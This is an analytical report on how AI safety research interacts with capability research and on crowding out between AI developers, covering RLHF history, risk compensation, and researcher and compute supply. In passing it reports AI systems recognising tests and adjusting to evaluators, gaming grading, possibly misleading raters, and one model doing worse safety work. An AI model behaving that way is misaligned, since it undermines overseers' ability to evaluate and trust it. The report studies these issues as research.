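Much of safety research lacks the direct tests that capability research has. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that a capability researcher can train a model, measure it and try again, but a safety researcher can't put a very powerful system in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does. The safety researcher has to rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests, and judge how much they reveal about the real danger. People are bad at such judgements, and an AI system trained to win their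 approval will tend to make the mistakes they don't catch. Agents that share the same training will tend to share the same mistakes, so a hundred results that agree may provide little more evidence than one. All this could happen even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work.

Stronger models can also be worse subjects for safety research. In a lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said that AI systems can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. A stronger model may be more like the future systems that researchers need to make safe, but its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that it is safe.

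Even if stronger models help safety research, they may help capability research more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that automating AI research could speed up both, but that safety may gain less because it is harder to measure. Suppose that, at today's pace, a safety solution is eight years away and a dangerous system is ten. If automation makes safety research twice as fast and capability research five times as fast, the dangerous system arrives in two years and the solution in four, which is too late even though safety research has sped up.

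Stronger models are therefore most beneficial if developers stay at one level of capability long enough to study it, which careless developers have little reason to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to racing partly because it leaves less time for research at each level.

### Research that more people cannot speed up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that capability progress can harm safety even when it brings much safety research with it. In *A note about differential technological development*, he replies to researchers who say their work advances capabilities but advances alignment more. He thinks most such work does more harm than good, because some safety research has to happen in sequence and adding people cannot speed it up.

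Soares illustrates this with a problem that needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four projects that take 25 years each, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, the long projects will finish with a year to spare. If someone's research brings AGI forward by two years, the long projects will not finish in time, even if that research also completes the other 900 person-years of work.

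By this reasoning, safety and capability research are substitutes because both use up calendar time. Soares expects the work of observing current models' behaviour to be fairly easy to divide among many people. Theoretical work is harder to divide, because it may depend on somebody finding the right concepts. Soares gives the example of general relativity, which seems to have needed a person to think for years. A field may also build up around slightly wrong ideas that a new generation has to replace, sometimes more than once. If this has to happen three times, a huge research effort in the last five years before AGI won't be enough.

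The numbers are only an illustration, and Soares describes the real situation as more complicated. But even in this example, some acceleration is harmless because the long projects have a year to spare. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) treats this kind of limit more formally, modeling a safety research fund from which some benefit leaks into capabilities and deriving a critical level of leakage. That level is higher if dangerous systems are further off or if the fund produces a lot of safety per unit of leakage, and lower if much safety work remains. The result depends on a simplifying approximation about how developers value safety, so the existence of a limit is more informative than any particular value for it.

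One reader of Soares's post found its argument persuasive if success requires a complete theory of alignment, but thought rougher methods might be good enough for systems of limited ability. Each system could then help to align the next, as some optimists about the default path propose, provided the methods always improved ahead of the systems. Another reader pointed out that all of Soares's historical examples come from mathematics and theory, while engineering often speeds up greatly when more people join, as it does in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. That reply is less convincing now that automated agents can find and test fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour in a couple of days, though it still has force for problems that nobody knows how to test.

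A further objection is that capability research may also have parts that people can't speed up. If the work that leaks from safety research helps only with the parts that many people could do at once, it doesn't remove a bottleneck, and AGI may arrive no sooner. The objection seems sound but is hard to apply, because researchers often discover which step was the bottleneck only afterwards.

AI researchers differ from additional people because they may take each research step faster. A system that works ten times as fast as a person could finish a 25-year sequence of steps in two and a half years, though running a thousand copies of it wouldn't finish the sequence a thousand times sooner. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the agents built each attempt on earlier ones, and they could do so quickly because every attempt took about half an hour of training and then received a score. A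 long theoretical project may have no such score for years, so agents working on one could also go wrong quickly.

By late 2026, Christiano gave a chance of about one in three that superintelligence, AI much better than people at almost everything, would exist within a year if development did not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). According to the interview's introduction, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control such a system, and the hope is that AI systems will work out the solution along the way. On that timetable, people would not have time to finish any 25-year project. Either AI systems would have to do the slow work much faster, developers would have to stop and wait for it, or a rougher craft would have to be enough.

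Another drawback of the slow projects for a careless developer is that they produce nothing to sell for decades. If Soares is right about how much of the problem they make up, ordinary commercial research will contribute little to that part and leave less time for it.

### Safety work that makes a better product

It is easier to test whether safety work makes products more useful. A developer can offer customers two versions of a product that differ only in the safety method, and see which version they choose and what they will pay. Without such a trial, one can look at the burden the method places on the developer, often called the safety tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures this tax by how complicated a method is to adopt and how much it reduces general capability, and predicts that developers will use methods with a low tax more often. The method it studies adds synthetic data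 to the material a model learns from at the start of training. This needs no new algorithm and seems to reduce general capability only slightly, so a careless developer would have little reason to refuse it.

A low alignment tax makes a safety method easy to adopt once it exists, but a careless developer has a reason to discover the method only if it would bring in money. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* lists projects that could serve both purposes, including making models more factual, getting them to follow complicated instructions and helping people check work that is too hard for them to judge alone. It tells researchers interested in capabilities that alignment work can make a product launch possible. Its most prominent example is RLHF.

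Counting everything on such a list as safety research is risky. A larger model may do better on a safety test simply because it understands the questions better. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism* proposes paying only for projects whose results have a low correlation with general capability. This measure comes from work by Ren and colleagues on "safetywashing", which means presenting capability progress as safety progress. The rule would suit a funder who wants to pay for what the market will not provide, but it would be a poor way to decide what makes systems safer, because a method can improve both safety and capability. The projects it excludes are often ones that careless developers would do anyway.

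### What reinforcement learning from human feedback did

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* gives Christiano's history of RLHF. Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015, when most machine learning researchers thought it impractical to train AI systems on expensive human judgements. In 2017, at OpenAI, Christiano considered starting with feedback generated by an algorithm, but Dario Amodei, Christiano's manager, argued for using real people, and the project succeeded. A trial with language models that year was not promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team on language models in 2018, which completed its first RLHF project in 2019. After Irving left, Christiano led the team as it refined the method until it seemed ready for products, then left OpenAI at the start of 2021. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the argument about how safety researchers had affected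 the pace of AI became much sharper.

Christiano never expected RLHF to solve alignment, since a sufficiently capable system might learn to mislead the people who rate it. But Christiano thought researchers needed a working version before they could study that failure or persuade others to take it seriously. Debate and other more ambitious methods also used many of the same parts. On whether RLHF sped up AI, Christiano argued that companies could get nearly the same commercial result by training models to imitate good answers, and that somebody would have adopted RLHF sooner or later anyway. Avoiding it might have slowed progress only until companies noticed what their models could do and abruptly caught up. Christiano's "wild" guess was that their own work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

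In Soares's example, the long projects have a year to spare, so bringing AGI forward by a few days would do no harm. But if a hundred people each brought it forward by four days and the effects added up, the projects would no longer have enough time. Christiano guessed that they were among the hundred people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top ten.

A commenter named Oliver disagreed strongly. Oliver thought that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that added something like $10 billion to investment in AI, and that RLHF deserved at least half the credit. After some discussion, Oliver and Christiano found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Oliver put total investment in AI for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was probably willing to accept an increase of that size, and estimated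 that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later. Oliver estimated 8 to 16 weeks, mainly on the grounds that this money would go more directly towards AGI than most investment in AI, and that there was a small chance of a much larger effect on the race. These are guesses about one product release, in which RLHF was only one factor.

Most of the disagreement was over whether imitation would have worked as well as RLHF. Oliver took Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a test. It became notorious for hostile behaviour in early 2023, appeared to have had the next best training after RLHF, and was, in Oliver's view, not a viable product. Another commenter added that average scores on ordinary tests are a poor guide to how a model behaves when thousands of people are trying to provoke it. This is a good point, and it suggests that RLHF was worth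 more to companies than the modest difference in test scores implied. But Sydney is at best weak evidence for Oliver's side, because the account of its training was an outsider's guess and it differed from ChatGPT in other ways, including its use of search results.

Oliver also complained that some people defended work on RLHF inconsistently, which seems to me the most useful part of the exchange for judging crowding out. They said the work mattered for safety because nobody else would do it, but did little for capabilities because somebody else would have done it anyway. If safety researchers brought the method forward by a year, they brought forward both its benefits and its harms. The two can still differ in size, but one can't discount only the harms.

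Christiano conceded something similar. They found the most convincing argument against the RLHF work to be that most of the follow-up research did not work well until models became stronger, so safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop the method and done something different in the meantime. If so, having the method early helped safety less than they had hoped.

It is unclear whether a careless developer would have found RLHF. Oliver noted that between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team, which Christiano believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good without the earlier work. Oliver answered that Schulman was also motivated partly by safety. The other companies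 may not have thought of the method, or they may have seen no need to pay for something OpenAI was already working on. The second explanation would be crowding out, but we can't tell from the history of one method which is right.

Evidence since then supports Christiano's account of RLHF's limits better than the hopes for its successors. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports on lectures in which Christiano warned that models are rewarded for high scores in training and are learning to game the grading. According to Patel's introduction to the interview, Christiano thinks fixing such problems and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Bowkis and colleagues report minimal progress, despite considerable effort, on training AI systems to do reliable work that people can't judge well. RLHF gave researchers real examples of the failure Christiano had wanted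 to study, but it has not yet led to a solution.

### Competition for one budget

Safety and capability teams may also compete for the same chips and engineers. A researcher could test this by finding a period when a company could not easily get more of either and checking whether one team's increase came out of the other's share. Comparing the teams' budgets over several good years would be misleading, because both can grow quickly when revenue does.

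Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention a seemingly clear case of substitution at OpenAI, which had committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to its superalignment team. The team was working on how to align systems much more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded it in 2024, and press reports said the company had never kept the commitment. One would expect this if safety and capability research were competing for scarce chips, though the reports alone can't show where the promised computing power went.

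Within a fixed budget, spending more on safety means spending less on capabilities, but safety spending can also increase the budget. Suppose a company spends 10 of its 100 units on safety and 90 on capabilities. It raises safety spending to 15, and the better product attracts enough new business to raise the budget to 110. That leaves 95 units for capabilities, so spending on both has risen. Whether this is good depends on which kind of safety the extra 5 units funded.

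People are harder to count than chips, because one person can do both safety and capability work. Christiano's team had to build a lot of software for training large language models before it could test RLHF on them. In the exchange with Oliver, Christiano thought the strongest case against the team's work was that people motivated by safety had helped train language models at all. He considered RLHF itself a smaller concern.

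As AI agents do more research, safety and capability work may compete more directly for chips. The $4 an hour in the experiment by Chen and colleagues covered only running the agent, and each attempt also needed half an hour on a high-end processor. A company that can use its computing power for either kind of research will have to decide every day how to divide it, and a careless developer will presumably choose the kind that brings in revenue.

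### When a safety gain pays for more capability

A developer that has become safer may respond to the improvement by building a more powerful system. This can happen only if concern about safety was holding the developer back. The test is what the company would release tomorrow if it became certain today that its systems were safe. If it would release nothing beyond what it already planned, concern about safety is not holding it back.

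Trammell works through the case of a single developer that does no safety work of its own. Other people do an amount of safety work S, and the developer then chooses C, which measures how capable its system is and how widely it is deployed. The probability of survival, meaning that the system does not cause a catastrophe, is

e^(−C/S).

Survival is certain when C is zero. It falls as C rises, and falls more slowly when S is large. The developer gets nothing if there is a catastrophe and C + k if there isn't, where k is how much better its leaders consider life without the system than a catastrophe. The developer therefore chooses C to maximise

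e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

Adding a little more C gains the developer one unit of benefit for each unit of C, if all goes well, but raises the chance of losing everything it already has. The gain and the loss balance when C + k = S. So the developer chooses C = S − k if S is greater than k, and otherwise does not deploy at all. Putting this choice back into the formula for survival gives

e^(k/S − 1).

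This falls as S rises whenever k is positive and S is greater than k. In the table, k is 1. The last two columns show what happens if useful capability is capped at 3.

| Safety work S | C without a ceiling | Survival | C with a ceiling of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

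Without a ceiling, each increase in safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. If the developer had kept C at 1 when S rose from 2 to 4, the probability of survival would have risen from 0.61 to 0.78. Instead it tripled C, and the probability fell to 0.47. This is rational by the developer's own standards, because its expected benefit rises from about 1.2 to 1.9.

This is because, in this model, safety work lets the developer add capability with less risk. Doubling S lets the developer double C at the same risk, so the developer chooses more capability. Trammell compares safety work to a better way of growing carrots, where carrots stand for capability and potatoes for survival. If carrots become cheaper, people will probably eat more of them, but they may eat fewer potatoes. At S = 1, the system would be so dangerous that the developer leaves it alone, and nobody is harmed. Similarly,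 if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes.

The effect of safety work on survival depends on k. If the leaders regard life without the system as no better than a catastrophe, k is zero and survival stays at 0.37 whatever S is. A company whose leaders expect to be ruined unless they launch might be close to this case. If k is negative, safety work raises survival, though from a very low level.

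A ceiling reverses the result because the developer eventually gains nothing by raising C. Once C reaches 3 in the table, all further safety work goes into reducing risk. The chance of survival therefore falls and then rises as safety work increases, a pattern Trammell expects to be typical. Flying recklessly would save an airline's passengers only a few minutes, so after aeroplanes became safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer. In car racing, by contrast, a little more speed is nearly always worth having, and Trammell notes that the evidence for risk compensation appears especially strong in the American racing series NASCAR. Real ceilings would rarely be so abrupt, so a safer aeroplane would still make pilots slightly less careful.

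A reader objected that AI developers were not holding back much for safety and perhaps never would, in which case safety work is simply good. Trammell agreed that they showed little restraint in 2024 but expected more if future systems offer enormous benefits along with large risks. So risk compensation may be weak for today's products but strong for the systems that matter most. Developers would also usually take time to respond to safety improvements, and risk would be lower in the meantime.

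Another reader of Trammell's post thought that developers and safety researchers have similar preferences and differ mainly in how large they believe the risk to be. The model can represent this with a developer that treats S as twice its true value and so chooses C = 2S − k. With k still at 1, survival is 0.22 when S is 2 and 0.17 when S is 4. Both figures are far lower than before, but survival falls by the same proportion as S rises from 2 to 4. A careless developer's overconfidence is therefore a serious problem in itself, but in this version of the model it neither creates nor removes the tendency to use safety gains to increase capability.

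The model leaves out rivals, so it doesn't show how they affect the size of the offset. The exponential formula is used for convenience, and other formulas give the same result if extra safety work still acts like a cut in the price of capability. Work that makes a moderately capable system safer, without making a much more powerful one look safe enough to launch, should cause a smaller offset. A careful developer could consider this when choosing what to publish.

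### When capability work produces safety solutions

A careless developer's capability research is most likely to yield a safety solution when the danger also makes the product worse. RLHF met this condition because rude and unhelpful chatbots are hard to sell. The developer must also be able to measure progress quickly, so that ordinary trial and error works, whether people or AI agents do it. The solution needs a low safety tax, or the developer may discover it and not use it. The work must also be short enough, or easy enough to divide, to finish before the dangerous system arrives. The slow theoretical projects that Soares describes would meet almost none of these conditions.

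A method that meets these conditions must still work on the hidden problems, and the developer must keep enough of the gain as safety. A ceiling on useful capability or a legal limit on what the developer may deploy would help with the second requirement. Without either, the developer may use a good method to justify a more dangerous system.

The conditions can hold for one problem and fail for another within the same company. They hold best for cheating and overselling on tasks where someone can build a reliable test, and Chen and colleagues have shown that research on such problems is becoming cheap. A careful developer that spends there is probably paying for discoveries its rivals would soon make. It would add more by working on problems that nobody can yet measure, or by building the first good tests for them. Once those tests exist, a careless developer with automated researchers could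 do much of the remaining work.

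## Counting the people and computing power that careful developers draw away

Careful developers crowd out discoveries most directly when they hire researchers away from careless developers. A careful developer that wants to work on problems nobody can yet measure needs researchers, and many of them already work at other AI companies. If only a few people can do safety research, this hiring leaves careless developers with fewer of them, and those developers may miss discoveries they would otherwise have made. The size of the loss depends mainly on how many new people take up safety research when pay rises.

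### A hundred researchers

Suppose there are 100 safety researchers, of whom careful developers employ 20 and careless developers 80. Careful developers then receive enough money to employ 80. If nobody else can do the work, all 60 new hires come from careless developers, which keep only 20. If the supply of researchers instead grows to 150, careless developers keep 70, so they lose only 10 people even though careful developers still hire 60.

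Economists describe the response of supply by its elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1 percent. Suppose careless developers have a fixed salary budget for safety, so they employ half as many people if pay doubles. If w is the new level of pay as a multiple of the old one, and η is the elasticity, pay settles where

100·w^η = 80 + 80/w.

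The left side is the number of people willing to do the work. The right side is the 80 people at careful developers plus the people careless developers can still afford to hire.

| Elasticity of supply | Pay, as a multiple of the old level | All researchers | Left at careless developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | 4.0 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.14 | 2.4 | 113 | 33 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 138 | 58 |
| 3 (supply grows by half) | 1.14 | 150 | 70 |

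The figure of 0.14 comes from *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025), which matched inventors on US patent applications from 1970 to 2019 with the stock market value of their patents. When the average value of patents in a field rose by 1 percent, the number of inventors applying for patents there rose by only 0.14 percent. The response fell from 0.17 percent before 1996 to 0.07 percent afterwards. If safety researchers respond like these inventors, careless developers lose 47 of the 60 people. But patent values are only a stand-in for pay, and an estimate based on small changes is a poor guide to what happens when pay more than doubles.

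Losing researchers can lower p_u, the careless developers' chance of a safe system, by a little or a lot. In the running example, the careful share rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the overall chance of a safe outcome starts at 0.48. If p_u fell in proportion to safety staff, it would drop from 0.4 to 0.1 in the first row of the table, reducing the overall chance to 0.38. In the last row, p_u would drop only to 0.35, and the overall chance would rise to 0.53. But if only 0.1 of the original 0.4 depends on discoveries the careless developers' safety staff have yet to make, p_u is still 0.325 in the first row, and the overall chance rises to about 0.52. So even with a fixed supply of researchers, the grant is harmful only if the researchers it draws away were likely to discover something important where they were.

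A careless developer can also lose its best people without its headcount falling, because it may fill the empty posts with whoever is available. One reader of Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post about jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, objected that if a safety-minded person refuses such a job, someone less skilled and less worried about safety will take it, and the beliefs of the whole organisation will gradually shift. By the same reasoning, a careful developer that hires a committed researcher away from a careless one leaves the careless one with worse safety work and one fewer person arguing for caution. Ellen would not count this as a loss, on the view that safety researchers help these companies sell more capable systems and look responsible while doing so. Ellen's view seems most plausible for researchers who work only on problems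 customers complain about.

### Evidence from research funding in general

Economists have asked for decades whether public money for research adds to private research or replaces it. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, noted that most research spending goes to salaries, so if the number of scientists hardly changes, more money mostly raises their pay. Using US survey data on wages, Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised pay significantly, especially for defence-related workers such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. According to Postrel (1999), in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, the study covered 1968 to 1994 and found no such gain for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence. This makes it more likely that federal money caused the increases, since general prosperity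 should have raised the other engineers' pay too.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If so, a programme credited with 100 extra research projects produced between 67 and 77. Companies that received no federal money were also worse off. Computer manufacturers, for instance, had to pay more for electrical engineers, so they could afford less research. Careless developers would be in the same position if a funder paid a careful rival to hire safety researchers.

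A company can use this effect deliberately. In the model by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, an established company sets the wage for researchers, and potential competitors then decide whether they can afford to enter. The company may hire more researchers than it would otherwise want, because each hire makes competing with it more expensive. In American industries, higher research spending by established companies was associated with fewer new firms, more strongly where the supply of researchers was less elastic. A careful developer could have the same effect on its rivals without intending it. The model also includes an opposing effect, because high wages today attract more people into the field later.

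In *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, Wilson studied the tax credits that American states offered for research between 1981 and 2004. In the long run, a 1 percent fall in a state's research costs raised research there by about 2.5 percent, but nearly all of the increase came from other states. An official who looked at one state alone would have called the policy a success. A funder could make the same mistake by counting forty new safety researchers at a careful developer without checking whether they came from other developers.

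The wider literature gives less reason for pessimism. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 33 sets of results and found that 11 reported public money replacing private research spending on balance. These made up 9 of the 19 results for firms or smaller units, but only 2 of the 14 for industries and whole economies. Part of this difference may be an illusion. If public money pushes up researchers' pay, companies' research budgets rise even when they hire nobody, so total spending can increase without any more research being done. Public and private money may also both go to an industry because it has just become promising.

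David and colleagues chose not to average the results, because the programmes and countries were too different. They were more confident about the conditions that make public funding more likely to increase private research: the public sector employs a small share of all researchers, the supply of researchers responds strongly to pay, the money comes as grants rather than contracts, and the returns to private research fall slowly as companies do more of it. The first condition suggests that hiring by careful developers does less damage while they employ a small share of researchers.

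In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) tried to separate the effect of public research money from the tendency of promising industries to attract both public and private funding. They used predicted changes in defence research, which presumably depend more on military needs than on commercial prospects. In data on industries in the mostly rich OECD countries and on firms in France, more public money led to more private research. An earlier version of the paper put the effect at 4.3 percent more private spending for every 10 percent more public spending. In an industry with $100 million of public research and $200 million of private research, another $10 million from the government would lead companies to spend about $8.6 million more. Data on wages and employment suggested that companies had hired more people, and had not just paid the same people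 more.

This is good evidence against the idea that public research always replaces private research, but weaker evidence about how funding affects the recipients' rivals. An industry that receives money can expand by hiring from industries that don't, and a funded French firm can hire from other French firms. Moretti and colleagues mainly measured what happened to the recipients, but the worry here is about careless developers, who don't receive the money. Goolsbee and Wilson come closer to that question, and both found that one party's gain was partly or mostly another's loss.

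The supply of researchers is probably more elastic in AI safety than in any of these cases. An electrical engineer needs years of training, while many machine learning researchers could start on a safety problem without another degree. Some people also choose safety research because they are worried, so openings and good supervisors may attract them more than pay does. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, pointed out that paying companies to do more research works only if more people become scientists, and proposed that governments fund their training. Similarly, if a careful developer spent part of its grant on training newcomers, its rivals would lose fewer people.

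### How many safety researchers there are

There is no agreed count of safety researchers at the leading companies. In March 2026, Olson published a "rough estimate" in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary in *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Mentat objects that the estimate does not define safety work. A team that filters insults and one that looks for hidden goals might both count, so the totals are a poor basis for comparing companies.

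About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety across companies, universities and nonprofits in 2025, and about 500 more worked full-time on AI safety policy and other non-technical work. These figures come from team web pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, plus a guess for each organisation. They leave out people who do some safety work alongside other duties, so the total effort is probably higher.

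The number of people working on technical safety had been growing by about 21 percent a year, which would add about 126 people to a field of 600. The forty researchers in the example at the start of this report would take up about a third of that growth. If they were all newcomers, hiring them would barely affect careless developers. But careful developers usually want experienced people, who are much scarcer. The growth rate also doesn't measure how much the supply of researchers responds to pay, because the field may have grown for other reasons.

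By Olson's percentage, if a careful developer expands in the same proportions as these four companies, about 97 of every 100 people it hires will do something other than safety. Its rivals will therefore lose mostly engineers, salespeople and capability researchers. That loss slows careless developers down, an effect the sum already includes as a larger careful share. A grant that pays only for safety researchers slows rivals much less and draws mainly from their safety teams.

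### The researchers who left OpenAI

The best-known example of safety staff moving between developers is the move from OpenAI to Anthropic, which Dario Amodei founded in 2021 with six other former OpenAI researchers (Dubach, 2026, *Two Anthropics*). Paul Christiano left OpenAI at about the same time. These departures did not stop OpenAI from doing safety work that helped its products, such as using reinforcement learning from human feedback in ChatGPT. OpenAI also later set up its superalignment team, an ambitious new project that customers had not asked for.

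Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in 2024 and went to Anthropic. *Senior Safety Researchers Departing AI Labs* (2026) quotes his public complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also left, reportedly after disagreements about safety, but did not join Anthropic. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

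Anthropic accounts for at most part of the loss. If Leike was right that managers had stopped supporting the work before the researchers left, OpenAI was already less likely to make the discoveries they had hoped for. Sutskever's case also suggests that some of them would have left even if Anthropic had not existed. An estimate of crowding out should count only the researchers who would otherwise have stayed and had the support to do useful work. Anthropic may have increased that number by offering unhappy researchers plenty of computing power and colleagues they already knew.

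OpenAI's safety work continued after 2024. If Olson's count is roughly right, OpenAI had more safety staff in 2026 than the other three companies together. Its staff also discovered that GPT-6 Astra was doing worse work on safety research. But without a comparable count from before the departures, nobody can say whether the effort shrank, or tell from a headcount what the people who left would have worked on. OpenAI can also read whatever its former researchers publish at Anthropic, which reduces the loss. Whether founding Anthropic was good on balance depends on much more than where researchers worked.

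### Whether too many are at Anthropic

In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, the alignment researcher Mark Xu argues that Google DeepMind needs more safety researchers. It has a lot of talent and owns many computers, so it could plausibly build the most capable models. Xu considers Anthropic's safety culture stronger, which makes it a more pleasant place for safety researchers to work. Xu suspects that researchers' preference for the more pleasant job leaves too few where they would do the most good. Xu had also heard that many researchers joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind, but had no first-hand evidence.

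An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose two developers are equally likely to build the decisive system, and a developer with n safety researchers has an n/(n + 50) chance of making its system safe. If one has 150 researchers and the other has 50, their chances are 75 and 50 percent, which average 62.5 percent. If each has 100, the average rises to about 67 percent. Xu concedes that bureaucracy may make researchers less productive at Google DeepMind. But even if the second developer wasted half of every researcher's effort, moving 50 researchers there from the first would raise the average from about 54 to 58 percent.

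The result depends on each additional researcher adding less than the one before. One reader said the answer depended on whether safety at a company is an O-ring process or a Swiss-cheese process. In an O-ring process, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, one badly done job ruins the rest, so a half-staffed team may be nearly worthless. In a Swiss-cheese process, each safeguard has holes but several layers together stop most accidents, so even a few researchers help. The reader added that the O-ring view might also make someone less keen to work at any such company.

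Others defended concentration more directly. Strong researchers learn from each other, and one reader guessed that Anthropic gave each of them considerably more computing power. The same reader thought a newcomer would find Anthropic easier to influence because it is smaller. Another thought Anthropic's safety culture was not yet good enough but could become so, while Google DeepMind's was too far gone. This reader also thought it would be valuable to have at least one good developer, but found it hard to say why. The reason is fairly clear under winner-only risk, since that developer might win, but under shared risk it can protect people from the other developers only by changing what they do.

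The replies on the other side were also persuasive. One reader pointed out that good alignment research is valuable wherever it is done, as long as it is published. Another thought people overestimated Anthropic's advantage, and credited Google DeepMind for its work on international coordination and its public engagement with arguments about catastrophe. People on Google DeepMind's safety teams agreed with Xu and invited applications, as one would expect, though their advice may still be good. The discussion is more useful for identifying the right questions than for answering them, because nobody in it had a count of researchers or a measure of what they achieved.

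Xu thought the choice between an AI company and an outside organisation probably mattered more than the choice between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This makes it less clear that careful developers can avoid crowding out by hiring from nonprofits and government institutes. Some of those organisations, such as the evaluation group METR, test systems from several companies. Hiring their staff doesn't take employees from a careless developer, but it may leave that developer's systems with less outside scrutiny.

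### Computing power

Chips can run short in a similar way. When a careful developer rents many processors, its rivals cannot use them. Supply is nearly fixed in the short run because a new chip factory or data centre takes years to build, but high demand eventually leads to more production. Ellen described AI companies buying graphics processors until they ran short, and asked how this could fail to make Nvidia and other producers expand. A large purchase may therefore leave rivals short of chips for a year or two, then result in more chips than there would otherwise have been.

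Developers depend on the same suppliers to different degrees. Xu worried that Anthropic did not own its computers, and that a supplier such as Amazon might build competing models and stop renting out most of its capacity. The research group Epoch AI studied job advertisements and found 21 openings at OpenAI for work on custom chips and none at Anthropic, which had no internal effort to develop its own. Job advertisements show whom a company wants to hire but are little guide to the computers it has. A developer with its own chips is harder for a rival to outbid, though it may still have to compete for space in the same few advanced factories. When a careful developer rents computers from a company that also builds AI, part of the grant helps pay for that company's next data centre.

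The effect on safety depends on what a careless developer cuts. Suppose it has 100 units of computing power and uses 90 for capability research, 7 for safety problems that customers notice and 3 for hidden ones. A careful rival then outbids it for 10 units. The careless developer will probably protect the 7 units that help it sell, end its work on hidden problems and take the remaining 7 units from capability research, which would shrink by about 8 percent. Cutting everything by 10 percent would instead leave 81 units for capabilities and 9 for safety.

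This trade might not be a bad one. Slower capability research gives everyone more time and makes the careless developer less likely to win, while 3 units spent without much conviction may not have achieved much. No one seems to have directly measured how companies divide such a cut. OpenAI reportedly failed to give its superalignment team the computing power it had promised, which suggests that work on hidden problems can lose resources even when a rival's purchase isn't the cause.

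A careless developer that has lost its safety team can replace much of it with automated researchers on well-characterised problems like those that Chen and colleagues gave their agents, if it can get the chips and wants to use them this way. For problems without good tests, it still needs people who can judge whether the results mean anything. A careful developer that hires those people and also buys chips during a shortage takes both from its rivals. It would do less damage if it ordered chips early enough for suppliers to build more and trained some of its own researchers.

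## Counting the findings and failures from which other developers learn

When a careful developer hires researchers and rents chips, it leaves fewer of both for its rivals. But if it publishes a safety method, their engineers may adopt it, and their managers may also decide that they no longer need to look for one. Developers also learn from each other's failures, and a careful developer may prevent some of those failures.

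### When one developer pays for what everyone can use

A published safety method is close to what economists call a public good, something everyone can use without leaving less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that this gives each company a reason to wait for another to do the work.

In the simplest case, crowding out is one for one, as it was for the chatbot firms that wanted a fixed total of safety data. A careless developer that wanted a fixed total of safety research, including what others publish, would do one unit less for each unit a careful developer published.

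Real companies rarely have a fixed target, but a similar result holds without one. The economist Peter Warr showed in 1983 that when two people pay towards a public good, moving money from one to the other doesn't change the total they provide. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed in 1986 that this holds as long as nobody loses more money than they were contributing.

Suppose a careful developer wants total published safety research to equal half of what it spends on everything else, while a careless developer is content with a sixth. Together they have 180 units of money.

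| Careful developer's budget | Careless developer's budget | Careful developer's safety research | Careless developer's safety research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 130 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 55 | 125 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| 60 | 120 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 70 | 110 | 23.3 | 0 | 23.3 |

In the first row, the careful developer has 40 left for everything else and the careless one has 120, so a total of 20 units of safety research satisfies both. If 5 units of money move from the careless developer to the careful one, the careful developer does 5 more units of research and the careless one does 5 fewer. Such transfers add no safety research until the careless developer has stopped doing any. They also don't make the careful developer more likely to win the race, because each developer still spends as much as before on everything else.

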